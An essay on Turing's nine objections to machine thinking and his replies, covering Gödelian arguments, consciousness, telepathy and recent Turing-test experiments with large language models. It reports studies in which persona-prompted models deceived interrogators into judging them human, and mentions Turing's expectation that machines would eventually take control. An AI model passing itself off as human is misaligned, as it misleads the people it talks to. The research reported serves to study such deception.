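# Turing's nine objections to machine thinking and his replies

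## The 1950 paper, and the objections from the soul and from fear

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, is about whether machines can think. Only a handful of electronic computers existed at the time. Turing, a British mathematician who had helped found the theory of computing in the 1930s, replaced the question with a test and predicted how well machines would do on it by the end of the century. Nearly half of the paper covers nine objections and his replies.

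Turing declined to define "machine" and "think". He argued that settling their meaning by common usage would turn the question of whether machines can think into an opinion poll. Instead, he proposed a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is "a man", and people now understand the imitation game, or Turing test, in that form, with an interrogator who questions a hidden person and a hidden machine in writing and must say which is which.

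Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest and leaves almost any subject open. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move and a sum. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing granted that a machine might do badly because it thought in a way quite unlike a person's. He took success as a sign of thinking but drew no conclusion from failure. For this reason Jack Copeland, who edited the paper for a 2004 collection, holds that Turing offered a criterion of thinking and not a definition.

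### Universal machines and the forecast

Turing admitted only digital computers to the game. They belong to a class he called discrete-state machines, which move in definite steps between separate states. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. Two small tables describe the wheel completely. One gives the next state for each present state and lever position, and the other gives the lamp's condition in each state. The same kind of table could in principle describe the computer then running at Manchester, although it had about 2^165,000 possible states.

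Anyone who has the table can calculate what the machine will do next, and so can a digital computer. An ordinary computer, given enough storage and speed and the right program, can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine. Turing called machines with this property universal. If any discrete-state machine could play the imitation game well, such a computer could too. An objection to machine thinking therefore has to hold for every program that anyone could write, not just for a particular design.

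Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions. The 70 per cent figure was only a prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out, but many readers have taken it for a pass mark. Turing's standard was the comparison with the game played by a man and a woman.

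The forecast came true more than two decades late, with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text and then from feedback. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that some versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 misled interrogators 30 per cent of the time. Its interrogators spoke to one witness at a time, which makes the machine's task easier because nobody can compare it with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with three parties in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and in May 2026 they published the full results, with a longer experiment added, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

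Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes and then judged which was human. Some models received only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received a "persona" prompt with instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the percentage of the 1,023 games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human, which would be 50 if they were guessing.

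| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right in only 27 per cent, where Turing had expected up to 70. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa meet his forecast across the two groups combined, though the undergraduates alone identified them correctly slightly more than 70 per cent of the time. Indistinguishability is a harder standard, and only the versions with a persona met it in both groups. A score near 50 could also come from bored interrogators guessing, though guessing cannot explain a score of 73. The test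 included ELIZA to detect such guessing, and interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games.

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, defended experiments of this kind against a paper by Restrepo Echavarría. That paper had argued that ChatGPT-4 fails the test and that nobody had yet run a minimally serious one. Giunti distinguished an absolute standard, on which interrogators are right no more than 50 per cent of the time, from weaker relative ones. Giunti judged that Jones and Bergen's result would be the first pass by the absolute standard, if others confirmed it.

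*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) raises two doubts about earlier experiments. It questions whether they allowed enough time, since one allowed two minutes and four or five messages per player, and how much of the machines' performance was due to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen addressed the first doubt with 396 new games of fifteen minutes each. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

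A Finnish experiment is relevant to the second. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let the model write its own prompt. Games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the model, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written language. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges could not decide. The sample is too small to rule out that judges are moderately better than chance. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue.

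Speech is still harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time, but Turing's game excluded voices.

He also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds this half true, because the use of words has changed but educated opinion has not settled. Claims that machines think are still quickly contradicted. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the title question of their *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and the philosopher Edward Feser posted a rebuttal the same month.

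### From five objections to nine

Turing had listed some of these objections before the 1950 paper. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website on Turing's life and work, recommends reading the paper as the successor to a 1947 talk and a 1948 report, both unpublished in his lifetime. The report, "Intelligent Machinery", opens with five reasons why people refuse to believe in intelligent machines, lettered (a) to (e). All five reappear in the 1950 paper as numbered objections.

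| 1948 | The reason for disbelief | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals | 2, "heads in the sand" |
| (b) | A religious belief that building such machines is irreverent | 1, theological |
| (c) | The very limited machinery that people had seen so far | 5, various disabilities |
| (d) | Gödel's theorem and related results about the limits of formal systems | 3, mathematical |
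| (e) | Any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its maker's | 6, Lady Lovelace's |

The 1950 paper added the objections from consciousness (4), the continuity of the nervous system (7), the informality of human behaviour (8) and extra-sensory perception (9). In 1948 Turing had treated the religious objection as a complaint about impiety and dismissed it, together with (a), as purely emotional. In 1950 he stated it as an argument with premises and a conclusion, and replied to it.

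Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that otherwise he would not have taken such pains over his opponents' fallacies. He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. A successful reply therefore removes a reason for thinking that machines cannot think, but does not show that they can. Turing read parts of the paper aloud, with a smile and sometimes a giggle, to his friend Robin Gandy, a logician. Gandy said that Turing intended it "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". That helps explain the tone of some of the replies and perhaps their haste, which shows most in the first two.

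### Objection 1: the soul

According to the theological objection, thinking is the work of an immortal soul, and God has given souls of this kind only to human beings. The objector concludes that neither other animals nor machines can think.

Turing accepted none of this but answered in theological terms. He argued that an omnipotent God could give an elephant a soul, and would presumably also give it, by mutation, a brain fit to serve that soul. The same argument applies to machines, even if people find it harder to accept. The builders would not usurp God's power any more than parents do when they have children, but would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

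Turing's appeal to God's omnipotence works against the claim that machines cannot think, because the second premise reports what God has done, and nobody can infer from it what God is unable to do. But the objector can retreat to the weaker claim that no machine does or will think, because God has not chosen to give any machine a soul. Omnipotence does not answer that claim. Turing partly saw the difficulty. He admitted that the dispute then depends on whether God would consider the circumstances suitable, and he left that question to the rest of the paper.

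His supporting remarks are weaker. To show how arbitrary the Christian view might look from outside, he asked how Christians regard "the Moslem view that women have no souls". Islam does not teach this. The Qur'an's fourth chapter promises paradise to believers who do good, whether male or female, and its thirty-third promises believing men and women the same reward. Turing also recalled that churchmen had once quoted Joshua and the Psalms against Copernicus. This is a fair warning against using scripture to settle questions of fact, but the premise about thinking and the soul does not depend on scripture. Aristotle argued three centuries before Christianity that the intellect has no bodily organ.

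Turing makes a more revealing mistake in a footnote. He had read in Bertrand Russell that, according to Thomas Aquinas, God cannot make a man without a soul, and he guessed that the reason was the soul's immortality. The passage is in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, not the *Summa Theologica*, which Turing cited. Aquinas's reason there is that a soul is part of what it is to be a man, so a man without one is a contradiction, like a triangle whose angles do not add up to two right angles. In this tradition, the soul is the form that makes a living body the kind of thing it is. An elephant with a rational soul would be a new kind of rational animal, and a computer with one would no longer be just a computer. When Turing calls machines "mansions" for souls, he assumes that a soul is a separate thing that could be put into any suitable body, a view Aquinas rejected.

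The stronger objection holds that the intellect is immaterial by nature, so no arrangement of matter amounts to thinking. "Antiqua et Nova", the January 2025 note on AI from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and culture, draws on this tradition. It distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from the direct grasp of truth, and treats both as powers of a single being, body and soul together. The note also objects that the "behaviour" Turing's test measures is only the performance of particular intellectual tasks. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

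Feser gives the philosophical case. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, begins by separating two questions: what it would be for a thing to have intelligence, which belongs to metaphysics, and how anyone could find out that it has it. The imitation game speaks at most to the second. For the first, Feser's most developed argument is in a 2013 article that builds on the philosopher James Ross, and it needs no appeal to revelation:

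1. Some human thinking has an exact content. A person who adds is adding, and is not doing something else that happens to give the same answers so far.
2. Nothing purely physical has an exact content of that kind. Saul Kripke's example is "quus", a function that agrees with addition until the numbers reach 57 and gives 5 from then on. A device that has only ever handled smaller numbers fits both descriptions, and its physical make-up does not settle which is correct, because any claim that it has malfunctioned presupposes what it was for.
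3. So that kind of thinking is not a purely physical process.
4. A computer's workings are purely physical, and its symbols mean something only because people give them a meaning. So it does not think.

Turing's reply does not answer this argument. The argument is not that God withholds a soul from machines, so God's freedom to grant one is irrelevant. If God did join an intellect to a computer, the intellect rather than the program would do the thinking, which is not the result Turing wanted.

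The argument is weak at its first step. A person's record of sums is as finite as a device's, and Kripke's puzzle was originally about people: nothing in anyone's past behaviour or experience seems to settle that they meant addition and not quus. Ross and Feser answer that nobody can coherently deny that thought has exact content, since the denial would itself have to be an exact thought and any argument for it would have to be valid reasoning. At most, this shows that people must take themselves to be adding, not that something immaterial makes it so. A materialist can say that whatever fixes the content of human thought, perhaps the history and function of the brain, could fix the content of a machine's as well. This contradicts the argument's second step, so the two sides are disputing what gives any thought its meaning, which test scores will not settle. Turing expected this, and wrote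 that people who held the first two objections "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

### Objection 2: heads in the sand

The second objection Turing considered comes from fear: the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He admitted that few people say this openly, but thought it affects most people who consider the matter. He thought it affects intellectuals most because they value the power of thinking more than others do and rest their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection deserved a refutation. He thought consolation would be more appropriate, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

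Turing's joke doesn't state the objection's error, which is that how bad something would be has no bearing on whether it is true. But a dreadful outcome can be a reason for acting, and Turing ignored this part of the objection. Someone who fears thinking machines has grounds for not building them, or for building them slowly and under guard, but only if such machines are possible. A person who takes comfort in believing they are impossible therefore gives up the best argument for caution. Turing also thought the fear had some basis. In a 1951 lecture he said that machines, once they had started to think, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

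Jones and Bergen worry that "counterfeit people" could displace real company and give influence to whoever runs the systems. They conclude that recognising the deception is a practical priority, and suggest research on whether people can learn to spot it. This is a legitimate way to reason from consequences, because the worry plays no part in their verdict on whether the models passed.

Turing suggests that people deny machine thought out of wounded pride. Even if this is true of most people who deny it, they could still be right, and an enthusiast's hopes are no better as evidence than a sceptic's fears. But if Turing's diagnosis is correct, then as machines improve, these people should keep redefining what is distinctively human as something machines cannot yet do.

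The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something close to this in 2023. People who had read about advances in AI rated the attributes that seem to set humans apart from machines as more essential to being human than people who had not. Transcripts of recent Turing tests fit that finding. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, sums and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A witness's lack of knowledge had become a sign of humanity, and verdicts that cited it were among the most accurate. Segersven and Henttonen found that Finnish judges most often looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, which they did in 41 per cent of their assessments.

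None of this shows that fear is at work. Nobody has comparable transcripts from 1950, and an interrogator trying to tell a person from a machine has good reason to ask about whatever still separates them. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that the test is increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness", now that machines answer many questions faster and more accurately than people do. The interrogator's habit becomes a problem when someone applies it to Turing's original question, whether machines can think. Chess and arithmetic counted as thinking when only people could do them. A critic who stops counting each ability as thinking once a machine acquires it will never have to admit that a machine thinks, and will learn nothing about machines.

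## Gödel's theorem, the nervous system and telepathy

Three of the objections Turing answers can be tested, because each implies that some question would reveal any digital machine as a machine. The mathematical objection (3) takes its question from logic and is the hardest of the three to answer. The other two rely on the continuous workings of the brain (7) and on telepathy (9).

### Objection 3: the trap question

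In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that has explicit rules and is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Turing preferred to argue from a related result of his own because it concerns machines directly. It shows that any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will get some wrong or never answer them. These questions describe a machine and ask whether it will ever answer Yes. Turing's 1950 paper only outlines the reasoning.

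Anyone who has the program of the machine under interrogation, M, can build a second machine, D, that contains a copy of M and a description of D itself. This isn't circular, because programmers have a standard technique for making a program reproduce its own description. D gives its copy of M the question "Will D ever answer Yes?" and then does the opposite of what M answers.

| M's answer | What D does | Correct answer | Result for M |
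|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stops without ever answering Yes | No | Wrong |
| No | Answers Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| None | Waits for ever, so never answers Yes | No | Silent |

M cannot give the right answer. If M stays silent, the right answer is No, and a person who has followed the table seems able to give it. But the person can know this only if they know that M will stay silent. They cannot establish that by waiting, since M might answer tomorrow. They need a guarantee that M never answers wrongly, which would imply that M will not answer this question.

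Another machine with the same guarantee could also answer No. Only M cannot, and the reason is that its answer would change what D does, not that M lacks some insight that people have.

A Gödel question would also be a poor way to tell the machine from the human in the imitation game. The interrogator would need the hidden machine's program to write the question, and a human witness given pages of machine description would probably give up too. The objection matters instead as a claim about what minds can do.

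Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He did not think this settled the matter, because people feel a genuine superiority when they catch a machine out. But he did not give that feeling much weight, since people often give wrong answers themselves. Each "petty triumph" is also over only one machine, never over all machines at once, and another machine may answer the same question correctly.

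The remark about human error is weak, because an objector can say that people err through carelessness, which they could in principle avoid, whereas M cannot avoid its failure. Turing had a better argument about error, but he hardly mentioned it in 1950.

### Machines that may be wrong

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) quotes the remark and states that a general version of Gödel's theorem requires every conclusion a system reaches about machines that never halt to be true, and a single program to be able to check the justifications. A machine that sometimes errs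 does not meet these requirements.

Suppose M may revise its answer. It answers No at first, runs D's program step by step, and switches to Yes if D ever answers Yes. On the trap question, M begins with No, so D answers Yes, and M then switches to Yes. M's last answer will be right for every other machine too. However, M can never indicate that its current No is final. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently worked out the theory of such trial-and-error machines in 1965.

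Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, argued that mathematicians' mistakes are an unavoidable consequence of their power to find entirely new methods. He wanted a machine that was allowed to err to make true statements more often than false ones. A machine that sooner or later made every possible statement would produce all the truths and about as many falsehoods, so its verdicts would be worthless. He also wanted the machine to learn, since repeating the same mistake would reveal that it was a machine.

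In the same talk Turing said that where the machine fails to answer, "a mathematician would be able to". A year earlier he had said that a very similar premise lacked any sort of proof. If he meant what he said in the talk, he cannot use his short answer of 1950, and his case against the objection depends on his arguments about error and learning.

### Newman's answer, Lucas and Penrose

People at Manchester, where Turing worked, were already discussing the argument from Gödel. Notes of a discussion there on 27 October 1949, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record an exchange between the mathematician Max Newman and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy. Newman pointed out that a definite rule produces the statements that a given formal system cannot prove, so a machine can produce them too. He concluded that logic cannot settle whether minds are machines.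 In his view, anyone who denies that they are must rely on a belief that machines cannot do anything radically new, which should be investigated by experiment. Newman thought the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, and the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 makes this question much less hypothetical.

Polanyi answered that the "semantic function" lies outside any formalisable system. This was a fair response to part of Newman's point. A machine can write down the unprovable statement by rule, but asserting that the statement is true requires some reason to trust the system the machine started from.

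Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned the theorem into a full argument against mechanism. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, S. Gödel's method gives a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in S". If S is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. The machine cannot produce this truth, but people can see that the sentence is true, and Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has an unprovable sentence of its own.

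According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas later described this as a scheme for refuting whichever machine a mechanist proposes. This answers Turing's complaint that beating one machine is a petty triumph, because anyone who claims that a particular mind is machine S needs S itself, not a cleverer machine, to match that mind.

The argument fails at the condition "if S is consistent". Lucas can assert the sentence only if he knows that S is consistent, just as the person facing a silent M needs to know that M never answers wrongly. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if a person's mathematical reasoning is such a system, that person cannot prove the sentence either. Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers raised this objection before Lucas published.

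Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, while people withdraw a contradiction when they notice one. But a contradiction could stay hidden and do no damage, or people might reason with a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Lucas also suggested that people cannot think without assuming that they are consistent, but that assumption could be false even if thinking requires it.

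Paul Benacerraf added that nobody can construct the Gödel sentence for a system they do not understand, and that the system behind human reasoning might be too complex for humans to understand. C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

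In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human could ever solve (Sieg, 2006, *On mind & Turing's machines*). He rejected the second possibility because he believed, like the mathematician David Hilbert, that reason can settle every mathematical question. The theorem does not support this belief. Gödel later said that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, though nobody could prove that it was equivalent.

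The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" procedure, and looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. Because of the word "knowably", his conclusion does not rule out Gödel's machine, a sound procedure that its users cannot recognise as sound.

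Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, finds a further difficulty in the second book, where Penrose admitted that his reasoning works equally well against oracle machines. These are Turing machines with an added black box that answers questions no Turing machine can. The reasoning also works against machines with stronger boxes. An argument that rules out every such model also threatens the kind of physical theory that Penrose hoped to find, and he called this conclusion "rather alarming".

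According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find these arguments not fully convincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. The lack of a proof of consistency is enough to defeat Lucas's argument, but it does not show that minds are machines.

### Machines that learn

Copeland reads Turing as having a different reply, based on learning. On this reading, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but becomes equivalent to a different one when it learns a new method of proof. It may then be able to prove a statement it couldn't prove before. As Copeland notes, Gualtiero Piccinini stresses that Turing wanted machines to alter their own instructions, which would let them develop in the same way.

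*The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025) asks why Turing took the objection so seriously, since a machine could be intelligent without matching the best mathematicians. It answers that the objection forces him to give up at least one of his core claims about machine intelligence. It also argues that the machine he had in mind for the imitation game is "enhanced" and not static.

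This is a plausible reading of Turing, but learning alone does not escape the theorem. Gödel saw that if the overall plan of development is mechanical, a single machine can sum up the whole series. A program that rewrites itself by fixed rules is still one program, so someone could build a D for it, and it could go further only with something from outside.

Copeland suggests that Turing would have named randomness, since he wanted his learning machines to have a tape of random digits. Random digits do make a machine's output uncomputable, but Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine that tosses coins cannot compute any particular function that ordinary machines cannot. Teaching and contact with others are better candidates. In his 1948 report, which Sieg quotes, Turing assigned the search for new techniques to "the human community as a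 whole", which a machine can also join. But if the whole community works mechanically, there is a trap question for it too, and there is nobody outside the community to notice it.

### The theorem and chatbots' false statements

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli applied the same kind of reasoning to LLMs in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They formally define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one. They list the possible models and the possible prompts, and define the correct answer to the hundredth prompt, for example, as one that none of the first hundred models gives. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many prompts. If the list consists of the successive stages of one model's training, further training never removes all the errors.

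The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are defined only to contradict the models, so it does not imply that a model must be wrong about medicine or history. The proof also applies to anything else that answers by computation, which may include people, so Turing's short answer works as well here as it did in 1950.

Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They proved that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. Both results can be true, because an infinite set of prompts, such as all those longer than anyone will ever type, can have a tiny total probability. The data needed may be far more than anyone could collect, so the proof doesn't show that existing models are close to reliable. It does show that the impossibility theorem cannot explain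 why chatbots get ordinary questions wrong. Suzuki and colleagues measure errors by how often they occur, as Turing did in 1951.

A model can also decline to answer (the third row of the table above). Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can admit uncertainty. Gödel's theorem allows for a machine that gives no answer, and a sensible person would often admit to not knowing.

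### Objection 7: the continuous nervous system

Unlike the nervous system, digital machines move between separate states. A small error in information about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. The objector concludes that no discrete-state machine can mimic the nervous system.

Turing agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine but denied that the interrogator could exploit the difference. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. Some of these machines typed their answers and so could take part in the game. When asked for pi, the analyser gives a slightly inaccurate figure. A digital computer cannot predict exactly which figure, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and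 0.06. Its answers average 3.1406 and vary as the analyser's might, so the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

Turing's reply to the nervous system objection is that the imitation game only requires a machine to behave as a brain might, not to predict what a particular brain will do. The objector may be right that no digital machine can make such predictions for long, because small errors grow.

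Turing assumed that the programmer could find suitable probabilities, but he gave no argument that this is possible for a brain. In theory, there are continuous systems that no digital machine could match. Sieg mentions neural networks that can compute more than any Turing machine, but only if their connection strengths can be arbitrary real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. Real nerve cells are noisy, and the noise hides all but the first few digits. The interrogator should therefore be unable to detect a digital machine whose steps are finer than the noise.

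None of this answers the view that thought or consciousness requires continuous processes, however a machine behaves. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend such a view of consciousness, which they call biological computationalism, in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025). They hold that brains compute differently from digital machines, by combining discrete events, such as the firing of a nerve cell, with continuous changes in a fluid medium. They also hold that a brain's levels of organisation cannot be separated, whereas software does not depend on most of what happens in the chip that runs it. They attribute this inseparability to the brain's need to save energy. They conclude that current AI systems are unlikely to reproduce conscious processing as it arises in living things.

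The pi example is irrelevant to this view, because a machine that reproduces the analyser's answers does not reproduce its continuous motion. Turing partly anticipated the point when he remarked later in the paper that even a wholly mechanical mind would not be a discrete-state machine. But brains have many features that digital computers lack, and Milinkovic and Aru need evidence that consciousness depends on the continuous processes in particular. The imitation game cannot provide that evidence, because they do not claim that the difference would show in conversation.

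### Objection 9: extra-sensory perception

Turing wrote that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming", and called the objection based on it "quite a strong one". Part of his worry was that, if telepathy is real, the idea that bodies simply follow laws of physics like the known ones would be among the first to be abandoned. He also feared that such effects might matter most in thinking.

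Turing also described how telepathy could let an interrogator identify the machine. The interrogator holds playing cards out of sight and asks each witness for the suit. The human witness, a good telepath, is right 130 times out of 400, and the machine, which can only guess, is right 104 times.

With four suits and 400 cards, guessing gives 100 hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼ × ¾), or about 8.7. The telepath's 130 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and a guesser would do that well about once in 2,000 attempts. The machine's 104 is within half a standard deviation of the average, as expected from guessing. If the telepath's true rate is 130 in 400, an interrogator who always picks the higher scorer as the human will be right about 99 per cent of the time. Five minutes of questions might allow only about twenty cards, and the same method would then be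 right about 70 per cent of the time.

Turing named no experiments, but he was probably thinking of J. B. Rhine's card-guessing studies at Duke University and those of the London mathematician Samuel Soal. In the early 1940s Soal tested a photographer, Basil Shackleton, with cards that each showed one of five animals. Shackleton seemed to guess the next card in the sequence far more often than expected by chance, and Soal's apparent precautions impressed many sceptics.

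Soal's data were false. One of the people who had looked at the cards said she had seen him altering figures on the record sheets. In 1978 Betty Markwick published a computer search of the lists of random digits that determined the cards. She found that Soal had reused sequences with occasional extra digits inserted, and that these extra digits usually coincided with Shackleton's hits. Without them, Shackleton's score fell to chance. Turing could not have known this, but he could have asked for independent replication before calling the evidence overwhelming.

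The Transparent Psi Project, published by Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues in 2023, was a careful modern test of precognition. Believers and sceptics together designed it to replicate a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture before the computer had chosen its position. Bem had reported 53.07 per cent correct. The new study sent its data straight to a public archive and used outside auditors. In 37,836 trials with 2,115 participants, 49.89 per cent of guesses were correct. The standard error for that many trials is about 0.26 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing, whereas an effect of the size Bem reported would have been nearly twelve standard errors above chance. The experiment didn't test telepathy, so it doesn't directly refute Turing's example. But Turing grouped precognition with telepathy,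 and nobody has produced a telepathic effect that sceptical laboratories can reliably repeat.

Turing proposed that, if telepathy exists, the competitors should be put in a "telepathy-proof room", which he said would "satisfy all requirements". He compared telepathy to a competitor listening with an ear to the wall while the interrogator talks to himself. This is a fair rule for the game because many people who show no telepathic ability can think, so a machine should not fail for lacking it, any more than for lacking a human voice.

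Turing's "telepathy-proof room" is not a practical solution, because nobody can build a barrier against an influence whose workings are unknown. Blocking telepathy would also leave two other problems that Turing himself raised. The interrogator might recognise the machine by clairvoyance, without asking anything, or might unknowingly use psychokinesis to steer the machine's random number generator towards the right suits in a card-guessing test.

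## Consciousness and the things machines supposedly cannot do

Under the argument from consciousness (4), a machine could do well in the imitation game without thinking. Turing took the argument from "The Mind of Mechanical Man", a June 1949 lecture by the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by a chance fall of symbols. When *The Times* asked Turing for a comment, he said that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine, but he replied more seriously in the 1950 paper.

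### Objection 4: knowing, feeling and being sure

Jefferson demanded that the machine know it had written the sonnet and that it have feelings, such as pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fuse. Turing added a claim that Jefferson had not made, that nobody can be sure a machine thinks without being that machine. He called this the most extreme form of the view and aimed most of his reply at it.

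Turing argued that if only a machine itself can know that it thinks, then only a man himself can know that he thinks. Everyone would then be entitled to believe that they think and others do not. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that it may be the most logical view to hold, but said that people avoid arguing about it by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson was not a solipsist, and concluded that Jefferson would probably accept the imitation game as a test.

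Turing described an oral examination, which teachers already use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it by rote. The examiner asks a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Jefferson had called making a machine signal feelings artificially "an easy contrivance". Turing thought that phrase fitted a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but not a machine that could keep up answers like these.

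The dilemma fails because Jefferson could reject both solipsism and the test. People have evidence besides behaviour that others are conscious. Each person knows that their own injuries hurt, and sees that others have the same kind of nerves, the same ancestry and the same childhood development. They can reasonably infer that other people feel pain too, but this inference does not extend to a computer.

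Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling in some cases than in others. It is evidence of a feeling only if it is more likely to come from something that has the feeling than from something that does not. A baby's scream meets this condition, since nobody has taught the baby to scream. But developers train an LLM on vast amounts of human writing about grief, so it would talk about grief in much the same way whether or not it felt any. Its talk is therefore almost no evidence for or against its feeling grief.

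Turing's examination is much better evidence of understanding than of feeling. Text about sadness is easy to imitate, but a good answer to a new question about a particular line of verse requires some grasp of metre and meaning. Jefferson had treated thought and emotion together, but Turing's reply works only for thought. Turing admitted there is a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

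In 1980 the philosopher John Searle also attacked the claim about understanding. In his Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written answers convince people outside that he is fluent. He understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding the memorised rules produced, which is the point in dispute.

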